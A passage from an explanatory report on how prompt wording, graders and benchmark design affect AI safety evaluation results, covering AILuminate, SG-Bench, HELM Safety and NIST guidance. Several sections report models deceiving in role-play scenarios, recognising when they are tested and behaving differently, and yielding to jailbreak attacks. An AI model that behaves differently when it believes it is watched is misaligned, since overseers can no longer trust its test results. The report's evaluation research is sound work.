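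In the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more when the team varied the prompt than when they repeated it unchanged. Most models showed the same tendency in the other two tests, but less clearly. Wording therefore seems to have some effect, though the team couldn't predict which changes would matter.

The experiment was too small to show whether capable models are steadier. The honesty and persuasion tests each used two original prompts, and the team ran each variation of each prompt four times. With only eight replies per model for each variation, a single different reply would move the score by 12.5 percentage points. Many scores also started close to 0 or 1, so they had little room to move in one direction.

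The hypothetical-framing result needs similar caution. The 26 variations and three tests give 78 combinations, of which about four would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The team acknowledged the risk of cherry-picking. Their final set of tests cost only about $80, so a developer could easily afford a set with far more prompts and repeats.

### When the format reveals that it is a test

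Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It complicates all these experiments because a new format may change behaviour only because it makes the prompt look more or less like a test.

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to measure this effect. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven more natural versions of each of 371 role-play scenarios, then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to choose the version that looked most like real use. With these versions, deceptive replies fell by 2.7 to 39.1 percentage points in all six models tested, although the smallest drop was not statistically significant. The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave well in tests and badly in real use.

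However, the rewriting sometimes changed the task. In the paper's example, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague. In the new version, a user asks for advice on spreading such rumours. A model might lie when playing a liar but refuse to help a real person deceive someone, even if it never considered whether it was being tested.

The probe may also have measured the layout of prompts rather than evaluation awareness. It came from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which found that probes could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in Llama 3.3 70B. But test prompts often have a distinctive layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) rewrote ordinary users' questions in the layout of benchmark items, and a standard probe labelled 94.5%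 of them as tests. That error rate fell to 7.2% when the probe's training data included both layouts for both kinds of prompt. Devbunova used only one small model, but the result calls for caution about Xiong and colleagues' method, because their rewriting instructions specifically removed labels, bullets and headings.

OpenAI has more direct evidence because it compared a test with real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI checked how often six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly comparable work from Codex, its coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. Depending on the model, they mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

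The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed it correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the aim was to resist a prompt injection. A model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concludes that evaluation awareness can make a test overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

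Rewording a prompt could change a model's guess in the same way. If one version of the insider-trading scenario looks like a test of honesty and another like a test of obedience, the violation rates may differ for a reason that rarely arises in real trading. The difference would still be format sensitivity, but its size in the test might not reliably predict its size in use.

The problem is growing as models improve. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic tested the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features linked to recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. This approach can help separate the effect of recognising a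 test from the effect of wording, since it changes how readily the model recognises a test without changing the prompt.

### How far Claude Sonnet 4's result extends

Claude Sonnet 4 had no violations across Aithos' 200 variants, which shows that a model can be insensitive to wording in at least one scenario. If the variants were a random sample of possible rewordings, this result would suggest that no more than about 1.5% of rewordings regularly cause violations. That limit applies only to this scenario, and the same model might still tell a customer that a faulty product is safe or hide a mistake in its own work.

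The result also does not show that the model made good trading decisions, since Aithos counted only illegal trades. A legal version of the scenario, in which the tip came from a public announcement, would show whether the model also refused legitimate trades.

Adding more variants of the same scenario would not solve the problem of evaluation awareness either. Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In the system card, quoted by Willison (2025), the company explains that the model often said it recognised the tests. Because the tests were many similar variants of three core scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them when it didn't say so.

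## Shared safety benchmarks and the models that grade them

Aithos advises developers to test with families of equivalent prompts, which would be easier if a widely used benchmark included them. The best-known shared benchmarks cover many harmful requests, but they mostly test each one in a single ordinary wording.

### AILuminate

The most ambitious shared benchmark is AILuminate, from MLCommons, an engineering consortium of companies and academics. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 hazard categories. Five are physical, such as violent crime and self-harm, and five are nonphysical, such as hate and defamation. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context, so a tester can leave them out where they don't apply.

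Each category has 1,000 practice prompts and 1,000 hidden ones, for 24,000 in all. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set and request the rest. MLCommons uses the hidden set for official grades and keeps it confidential so that developers can't train on it. Half of the prompts imitate a naive user who asks for something harmful outright. The other half imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a researcher.

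A system's score S is the percentage of its replies that violate the benchmark's standard. Most grades depend on how this compares with a reference score:

ratio = S(system) / S(reference)

The reference comes from the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and MLCommons uses the worse of their two scores.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies violate the standard |
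| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 up to 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

AILuminate tests many different requests once each. Its rules require novel prompts. Suppliers could write several variants of one idea, but these could not be "essentially the same prompt". This rule makes sense for estimating an average. If a benchmark used five wordings of each request, and the results for any two wordings had a correlation of 0.5, then 12,000 prompts would estimate the average only as precisely as 4,000 unrelated ones. But the rule also excludes the paraphrases needed to test format sensitivity.

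The French version could provide some of the missing pairs. MLCommons added French in version 1.1, according to TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*. Suppliers could build the French, Hindi and Chinese sets partly by machine translation with human revision, so MLCommons may hold many requests in two languages. It publishes the French results on a separate page and grades only whole systems and hazards. These grades don't show how many requests drew unsafe responses only after translation.

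Relative grades could even hide a change in the average violation rate. Suppose a system's rate is 2% in English and 4% in French, while the reference system's is 4% in English and 8% in French. The ratio is 0.5 in both languages, so the grade is Very Good in both, although the system gives harmful replies twice as often in French.

AILuminate also has no measure of over-refusal, because all its prompts try to draw out a harmful reply.

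### AILuminate's jailbreak test

A second MLCommons test comes much closer to a paired design. MLCommons sends 1,200 AILuminate prompts unmodified to get a baseline. A program then turns each prompt into several attacks, using methods such as role-play, indirection and translation. The grader receives the original prompt with each reply, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

The main result is the Resilience Gap, MLCommons' term for the difference between a model's baseline safety score and its score under attack. All 39 models tested scored lower under attack.

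If MLCommons replaced the attacks with everyday paraphrases, the same test procedure would measure format sensitivity on harmful requests. MLCommons would also have to count the requests whose results changed in each direction and add harmless prompts. Because the 1,200 prompts are public, a developer could train on them and improve the baseline score without improving the score under attack, which would make the model appear more sensitive than before.

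Version 0.5 of the test covers only English, and MLCommons says that the grader makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives three systems a safety grade of Very Good, but the results are anonymous, so a buyer can't find out which systems they are. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in early 2026, but in June its website still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

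Two MLCommons side projects suggest that the organisation sees the value of varying a prompt. One looks for stereotypes using pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, much like OpenAI's test with names. In the other, the testing company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to a model's replies and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a fixed benchmark may miss important variations, though the PRISM Eval result comes from deliberate attacks.

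### Newer public rankings

Some newer projects do measure over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. It combines five tests into one score, and a model scores higher by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones on similar topics. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. One of the five tests checks whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

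Another component is based on Scale AI's *Fortress*, which pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one on roughly the same subject. A format test would instead keep the intent the same and change the wording. A model that refuses the harmful prompt in a pair and answers the harmless one can tell the two apart as written, but it might not if they were worded differently.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without safety filters. This makes the comparison consistent, but an open-weight model's score applies to Artificial Analysis' installation and not necessarily to other hosts'.

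Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 model releases. Its prompts are private, and its tests of chemical and biological safeguards use jailbreaks. *SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025) is closer to ordinary use. It tests whether models give the necessary warning in response to naive questions built around 104 established safety facts, such as the danger of choking on certain foods. Several questions test the same fact, but they can describe different situations, so a missed warning may be due to something other than wording.

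### HELM Safety

Companies had been reporting different safety tests or none, a problem that *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tried to solve. It cites a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

Their answer, from Stanford University, was a collection of five existing benchmarks:

- BBQ, with 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias
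- SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 plainly harmful prompts
- HarmBench, with 321 harmful prompts
- Anthropic Red Team, with 38,961 attacks from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies
- XSTest, with 450 safe and unsafe prompts

The five benchmarks together cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Kaiyom and colleagues ran all five on 24 models and checked which results the models' developers or the benchmarks' creators had already published. Of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark, only 17 had a full published result, and another nine had results for an earlier version of the model. For 13 of the 24 models, including GPT-4o and all three versions of Llama 3.1, they found no published results of either kind.

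HELM Safety filled those gaps with comparable results, but it didn't include rewordings of the same request. It is now mostly a historical record. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept the software running since 1 June 2026, and nobody will add new evaluations to the leaderboards. Part of it had also become too easy. The catalogue entry for Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, which generally means the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart.

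### SG-Bench

At least one benchmark did set out to vary the prompt. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, collected 1,442 harmful requests and used them in four ways. They sent each request directly and in six jailbreak styles. They also asked the model to choose between a harmful answer and a refusal, and to judge whether a given reply was safe. The failure rates for four of the 13 models were:

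| Model | Direct request | Jailbreak | Multiple choice | Judging a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.00% | 0.02% | 4.30% | 7.66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00% | 13.56% | 6.45% | 15.11% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.70% | 47.07% | 15.39% | 40.43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.08% | 7.37% | 66.08% | 42.96% |

Llama 3 8B almost always gave a safe reply to a direct request but did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. The difference isn't purely an effect of format, because choosing the better of two answers is a different task from answering. Some models also failed by refusing to choose. For Llama 2 13B, these refusals made up 13.9 percentage points of its 31.6% failure rate on multiple choice, and few people would call them unsafe.

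Mou and colleagues then added common kinds of prompt. A system prompt that gave the model the role of an AI assistant reduced failures on the jailbreaks for all 13 models. Mistral 7B's failure rate fell from 47.1% to 26.4%. A system prompt that described the task instead had mixed effects and made four models less safe. The published comparison applies these system prompts only to the jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how much they would change replies to direct requests.

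SG-Bench seems to have developed little since Mou and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2024. They planned to add longer conversations and tests of code. In April 2026, their code page had no published releases, and its sample commands still ran Qwen2-7B, a model from 2024.

The project also provided early evidence that measured failure rates depend on the grader. When Mou and colleagues gave the same replies from six models to four graders, GPT-3.5's failure rate ranged from 14.9% to 38.7%. The role prompt had changed that model's rate by less than 8 percentage points, so the choice of grader mattered about three times as much as the change of format. All four graders still ranked the six models in the same order.

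### Twelve versions of the grader's instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* found in April 2026 that even a single grader's rates can depend heavily on its instructions. The researcher collected one reply from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the whole set 12 times with different instructions. The replies stayed the same, so the variation could not have come from the tested models.

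The instructions differed in structure and framing. Half told the grader to break each reply into separate claims and check them one by one, and half asked for a single overall judgement. Within each half, some instructions gave the grader the role of an experienced safety expert and others simply stated the task. That makes four kinds of instruction, and the researcher worded each kind in three ways. All 12 used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the grader called harmful was:

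| Kind of instruction | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert role | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, no role | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall judgement, expert role | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall judgement, no role | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

Structure and framing are the same within a row, so differences there come from wording alone. Row averages differ mainly because of structure and framing. For DeepSeek V3, asking for an overall judgement raised the average rate by about 7 points, while rewording changed the rate by 14 to 20 points within each row.

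Across the six models, the highest and lowest of the 12 rates differed by a mean of 13.4 points. The mean difference for rewording alone was 10.8 points, which is somewhat higher than the effect in a typical row because it uses each model's row with the widest spread. Ranges don't add up, so the ratio of these two figures (81%) isn't the share of variation caused by wording. But structure and framing changed the average rate by only about 3 and 1.5 points, so wording clearly had a larger effect than either.

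The third wording was the strictest in every row of the table. The researcher suggests that calling the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" may have made it stricter. This can't be the whole explanation, because the third wording had much the same effect in the two rows where the grader was given no role.

Most of the disagreement was about copyright. The share of replies to copyright requests that the grader labelled harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points across the 12 instructions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't vary at all. With all six models pooled and the categories weighted by size, the combined rate for the 300 requests outside copyright can't have varied by more than about 3.5 points. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful is a matter of interpretation, and the grader's instructions apparently affect the decision.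 Scores for weapons or hacking requests are much less likely to depend on the instructions.

Rankings changed too, mainly in the middle. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 instructions, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often swapped places. A benchmark with one fixed set of instructions would have ranked one above the other without showing that a different set could reverse the order.

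The experiment has no human labels, so it can't show which of the 12 instructions was the most accurate. The researcher also didn't repeat the grading with identical instructions, so some of the differences may be noise, though noise is unlikely to explain gaps as large and consistent as those for the third wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own replies along with those of the other five models, which could have affected its place in the ranking.

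### Separating the grader's errors from the model's behaviour

A change in a safety score can come from the tested model or from the grader. Let p be the true share of unsafe replies, d the share of unsafe replies that the grader detects, and e the share of safe replies that it wrongly calls unsafe. The measured rate is:

m = d × p + e × (1 − p)

If d and e are the same in two formats, the measured difference between the formats is (d − e) times the true difference. A reasonably good grader will then slightly understate a format effect, but it won't produce one where none exists.

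Comparisons between formats become unreliable when the grader's errors depend on the format. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 5% of requests in both English and Chinese, and the grader detects 90% of them in both languages. If the grader also wrongly flags 1% of safe English replies and 4% of safe Chinese ones, the measured rates would be 5.5% in English and 8.3% in Chinese. The test would show a rate about 50% higher in Chinese, though the true rates are equal.

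A format test must therefore use one grader, with the same instructions, for every format. If the April researcher had graded DeepSeek V3's English replies with one wording and its Chinese replies with another, the change in wording alone could have produced a 20-point difference.

Using the same grader for every format is necessary but not enough, because the replies also change with the format. A model may answer a Chinese request in Chinese, or a casual message in a casual tone. The April paper cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes in the style of a reply added up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful replies that a grader missed. People therefore need to check a sample of the labels from every format, as Zhou and colleagues did. But if 5% of replies are unsafe, a random sample of 100 will include only about five unsafe ones, which is too few to estimate how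 many the grader misses.

AILuminate's approach to grader error shows why checking a grader on one format isn't enough. Its grader, a confidential combination of several models, is tuned to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe replies. Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty in the scores. They argue that dividing a system's score by a reference system's score cancels much of this error, because the grader also flags too many of the reference system's replies. This is plausible when both systems answer the same prompts in the same format. But the division doesn't correct a comparison of one system's results in two formats if the grader makes more mistakes in one of them.

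### Averaging over several grading prompts

One remedy is to word the grader's instructions in several ways and average the results. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested this on models that classify combinations of images and text as safe or unsafe. They wrote 15 versions of the instructions and ran them on seven models and two benchmarks. They recorded the probability that each model gave to "unsafe" as its first word, rather than a verdict.

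Rewording the instructions changed these probabilities a lot. The standard deviation for a single input across the 15 versions averaged between 0.16 and 0.30. Inputs whose probabilities varied more were misclassified more often, so disagreement between versions can help identify doubtful cases.

To measure how good the probabilities were, Weng and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ

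Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the correct label for input i, and n is the number of inputs. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A model that always answered 50% would score 0.693.

The average of the 15 probabilities had a lower NLL than the best single version in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. This held even though Weng and colleagues picked the best version using the correct labels, which nobody could do in practice. Averaging just three versions gave 60% of the improvement over a typical single version. That is probably practical for a tester, since it only triples the amount of grading.

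On UnsafeBench, the average beat a constant guess of 40.3%, the share of unsafe inputs in the benchmark's training data, for six of the seven models. On HoliSafe-Bench, it beat the same constant for only two models. Its mean NLL there was 0.743, worse than always answering 50%, although it still ranked inputs by risk better than chance.

Weng and colleagues also tried calibration, which uses labelled examples to correct a model's probabilities. With labels from UnsafeBench, one carefully chosen and calibrated version beat the calibrated average for all seven models on new inputs from the same benchmark, but on HoliSafe-Bench the calibrated average did better for six of the seven. Decision thresholds set to flag no more than 5% of safe inputs on UnsafeBench flagged more than 5% on average on HoliSafe-Bench, with or without calibration.

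These were fairly small open models that judged images and gave probabilities instead of written verdicts, so the exact figures may not apply to a leading model that grades a chatbot's replies, but the problem of transfer probably does. If a tester calibrates a grader on tidy English prompts, its threshold may be wrong for slang or Hindi. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the versions share. The mean of the 12 rates for DeepSeek V3 is about 26%, which is steadier than any single rate, but without human labels nobody knows whether it is closer to the truth than 13% or 37%.

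## US and international guidance on automated evaluation

Two public documents from 2026 give testers general advice on wording prompts, repeating runs and checking graders. One is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, and the other is from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Both recognise that prompt format can change a score. But they deal mainly with capability (how well a model can perform a task), and the network's document leaves out tests of refusal.

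### The NIST draft

NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. The draft covers three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

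Each stage has a passage relevant to format sensitivity, and researchers at Princeton University cite all three in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In practice 1.1, on objectives, NIST lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice and notes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". Section 2.1.2, on test settings, discusses prompt sensitivity and mentions sensitivity analyses, in which a tester reruns the test with a different setting to see whether the score changes. In practice 3.1, on statistics, NIST warns that an analysis may not account for prompt format, although format differences "may introduce random or systematic variations".

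NIST focuses on capability but says that many of the practices also apply to other model properties, such as robustness, so an evaluator could follow the draft when testing refusals. NIST also suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual test items as well as averages, which would be especially useful for refusal testing. If a developer published item-level verdicts for two formats, readers could count how many responses changed from safe to unsafe and how many changed from unsafe to safe. OpenAI's system cards don't let readers do this when comparing two models. A developer could publish the verdicts without the harmful prompts.

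NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. In July, the international network's document still linked to the January draft. A final version may have a different number and name the centre differently. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which produced the draft, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, NIST published a new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and colleagues, 2026) as SP 2400-102; the series was formerly numbered AI 100-2.

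### What a margin of error leaves out

The warning in practice 3.1 matters because the usual margin of error doesn't include format. As the Princeton researchers summarise it, the draft counts two sources of variation in a score. A model may answer the same item differently on another run, and another sample of items might have been easier or harder. With n items and k runs of each, the standard error of an average score is roughly:

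SE² = V(items)/n + V(runs)/(n × k)

V(items) is the variance between items and V(runs) is the variance between runs of one item. Both terms shrink as the tester adds items, so a large enough test will report a very small margin of error. If the average also depends on the format, and the tester draws m formats at random from those that people use, the formula needs a third term:

SE² = V(items)/n + V(runs)/(n × k) + V(formats)/m

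A test with one format has m = 1, and no number of extra items will reduce the third term.

Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 5% of requests on average, and that rate varies between formats with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If 1,000 requests were tested in one format, the reported standard error would be about 0.7 points, but the true standard error for ordinary use would be about 2.1. Testing 10,000 requests in that format would cut the reported error to 0.2 but the true error only to 2.0. Testing the original 1,000 requests in each of five formats would cut the true error to about 1.1, with 5,000 replies to grade instead of 10,000. NIST has a separate report, AI 800-3, on statistical models that can estimate uncertainty more precisely.

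This formula measures only changes in the average. If a model refuses different requests in each wording, a pattern Zhou and colleagues found in August, V(formats) could still be close to zero. A tester therefore also needs the item-level results.

### The Princeton comment and the study behind it

The Princeton researchers thought that prompt sensitivity was a more widespread problem than the draft suggested. They based their comment on their study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), for which they tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks over several steps with tools. The researchers scored them on twelve metrics in four groups, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

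- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness, or how well it copes with technical faults, changes in its environment and reworded instructions
- predictability, or whether its confidence matches its chance of success
- safety, or how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results

They ran each task five times because agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how consistently they complete each task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of runs on 100 tasks. If the first always fails the same 30 tasks, it will complete the other 70 in all five runs. If the second has an independent 70% chance of success in each run of every task, it will complete only about 17 tasks in all five. A business could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do, but it couldn't do this with the second because that agent could fail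 any task.

To measure robustness to rewording, the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning and looked at how the agents' performance changed. The comment gives neither a formula for this metric nor the models' scores. A simple version would be a ratio:

R = success rate with reworded instructions / success rate with the original instructions

An agent whose success rate fell from 70% to 63% would score 0.9. This ratio, like an average refusal rate, would miss changes that cancel out. Some of those changes would show up in each task's variance across runs, which the researchers recommend that evaluators publish.

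The agents often handled real technical failures well, such as timeouts and malformed responses, but trivial changes in the phrasing of an instruction could make them fail or act differently. The researchers found that success rates rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. That reliability figure combines consistency, robustness and predictability, so it doesn't show whether robustness to rewording improved. The newest models in the study are about a year old, and the researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

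The study is closer to ordinary use than the multiple-choice experiments of Sclar and colleagues or Seleznyov and colleagues, since an agent that misreads an instruction may delete a file or refund the wrong customer. Its safety metrics concern rules within a legitimate task, and it doesn't cover refusals of harmful requests. In a simulated customer-service job, for example, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The comment treats rewording and safety as separate dimensions and doesn't report whether rewording changed the number of violations. A tester could find out by running the same reworded tasks and counting broken rules instead of completed tasks.

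The researchers asked NIST to make reliability a fifth principle of test design, alongside comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. They also wanted evaluators to choose benchmarks that allow systematic rewording, and to report how much the rewording changes performance. Their proposal conflicts with cost control, because running five wordings five times each takes 25 times as many runs as a single pass. A small testing company may not be able to afford that for an agent that works for an hour on each task. The objection is much weaker for refusal tests, in which a model answers one short message.

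### NIST's later work

In January, NIST said it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), is meant for organisations to build their own assessments rather than use a fixed benchmark. ANSI, the US standards body, describes it as a four-stage method in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital could include questions from patients in several languages and styles. But if every organisation designs its own test, the results won't show which of two models is more sensitive to format.

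The next draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November. NIST asks for comments by 22 February 2027 on practices for measuring uplift, which is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. In uplift studies with human participants, wording varies naturally to some extent because people phrase their own questions and try again when a model refuses. But the main result of these studies is what participants achieved, so it might not show a refusal that someone overcame by rephrasing.

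The centre does study how models handle risky requests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, which Scale AI developed with CAISSI. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use. Whether they answered did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Borderline questions like these would suit a format test, because a model with no firm basis for refusing seems more likely to be affected by phrasing. FedScoop doesn't mention any comparison between wordings.

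### The international network's document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After members met in Seoul in July, the UK's AI Security Institute announced the Network's first best-practice document in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, builds on the NIST draft and addresses third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test other companies' models.

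The Network's guidance covers ready-made, automated tests, mostly of capability. It excludes safeguard testing and propensity evaluations, among other subjects. It defines safeguard testing as "adversarial probing" for vulnerabilities, and includes refusal tests even when they are automated. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so they would include Aithos' insider-trading scenario. A format test for refusals or honesty would fall under one of these exclusions, so an evaluator could follow all of the guidance without running one.

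The Network says it chose to cover automated tests because they are cheap to run on a large scale, can be applied consistently to different models, and are probably where new evaluators will start. It calls the excluded areas important and says it may cover them later. These reasons explain why it left out long studies with human participants, but not why it left out refusal tests, which it acknowledges can be automated. An evaluator can run XSTest's 450 short prompts automatically, for example. The Network directs readers to other organisations' guidance on agents and uplift studies, but recommends none on refusals or propensities.

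There may be good reasons that the document doesn't mention. Graders often disagree about whether a partly helpful answer is harmful, as Al Hasan and Biswas found, whereas a science quiz usually has an answer key. Governments may also avoid publishing detailed advice on testing safeguards because attackers could use it. Neither reason applies well to over-refusal, since graders agree on it much more and a list of harmless questions is of little use to an attacker.

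Classifying refusal tests as adversarial also leaves no place for tests of ordinary variation in how people write, which don't probe for vulnerabilities. For example, a tester might send 250 harmless questions in plain English and then in polite, hurried and misspelt versions.

### Finding the best prompt or comparing ordinary ones

Much of the document is about capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do when a tester prompts it well. The Network points out that a model's results on a prompt that suits it badly are weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. It therefore allows evaluators to adjust the prompt, the layout and settings such as reasoning effort for each model, provided they score all the models' answers by the same criteria.

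The evaluator divides the benchmark into three parts: perhaps two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for trying out prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. With 500 questions, the split might be five, 370 and 125. The evaluator must not look at the last group while tuning. Otherwise, they might choose a prompt that happens to suit those questions, and the score would be too high.

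This is a sound way to measure capability, but it reveals very little about format sensitivity. Suppose a model scores 60%, 70% and 85% with three prompts. The evaluator picks the third and checks it on fresh questions to guard against a lucky match between the prompt and the original questions. The published score will be about 85%. A user who writes something like the first prompt will get correct answers about 60% of the time, but that lower score won't appear in the report.

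For refusals, the best prompt depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in one wording, 90% in another and 70% in a third. An evaluator testing for dangerous knowledge should prefer the third, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. As an example of tuning, the Network says an evaluator may adjust prompts "to reduce refusals". A company that wants to advertise its safeguards would prefer the first. A school or a bank couldn't tell from either figure alone how the model will respond to the mixture of wordings its users send.

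The Network recognises that some tests should measure typical performance. It advises evaluators to match the prompt format and style of interaction to real use, as far as is practical, and notes in passing that the EU's code of practice requires evidence that results hold outside the test. For a customer-service chatbot, the test prompts should therefore resemble messages that customers write. Following this advice would remove one source of error, unnaturally tidy test prompts, but an evaluator could satisfy it with a single realistic format, even though customers write in different ways.

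Evaluators who follow the document will produce some of the missing evidence anyway. The Network asks them to record every prompt and setting they tried, including discarded ones, and how each change affected the results. For a capability test, these records would show how much the score varied with the prompt, without further testing. The prompts would not be a fair sample of ordinary wording, because the evaluator writes each new one after seeing how the last one did. Still, publishing the range of scores, such as 60% to 85%, would be more informative than publishing only the highest.

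How evaluators summarise results matters as much as which prompts they choose. The Network recommends an average for typical performance and a worst-case figure for risk assessment, and warns that the method of combining several attempts at one item changes what the score means. If a model gives harmful help in one of five wordings of a request, the average for that request is 20% unsafe. A majority vote would count the request as safe, while a rule based on any failure, like Zhou and colleagues' union rate, would count it as unsafe. The same kind of rule makes a model look more capable in capability tests, where pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

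### Templates, hosts and refusal counts

The Network gives its most specific advice on chat templates. It tells evaluators to keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the prompt templates, model version, host and scoring settings. With such records, Gu and colleagues could have recovered the template for the model they ran through a hosting company. Anyone repeating a safety test in a second format would also know exactly which format was used first.

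It also warns that a host may serve a model in a "degraded state" because of a faulty chat template, a software bug or reduced numerical precision, and that average scores may not reveal the fault. It recommends running the exploratory items, comparing the results with the developer's published scores or other evaluations, and investigating any large discrepancy. This would expose a malfunction like Kimi K2's tool-call failures on vLLM.

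Five items are too few to detect anything subtler. A model that is right 90% of the time will answer all five correctly in 59% of attempts. If a bad template reduced its accuracy to 70%, it would still get all five right in 17% of attempts. The Network describes its sample sizes as a rule of thumb, so an evaluator can use more items. But more capability questions wouldn't help if the fault affected only refusals, and the checks that Moonshot and OpenAI give to hosts would also miss such a fault. An evaluator would also struggle to find a refusal rate to compare with, because developers usually calculate theirs from private prompts.

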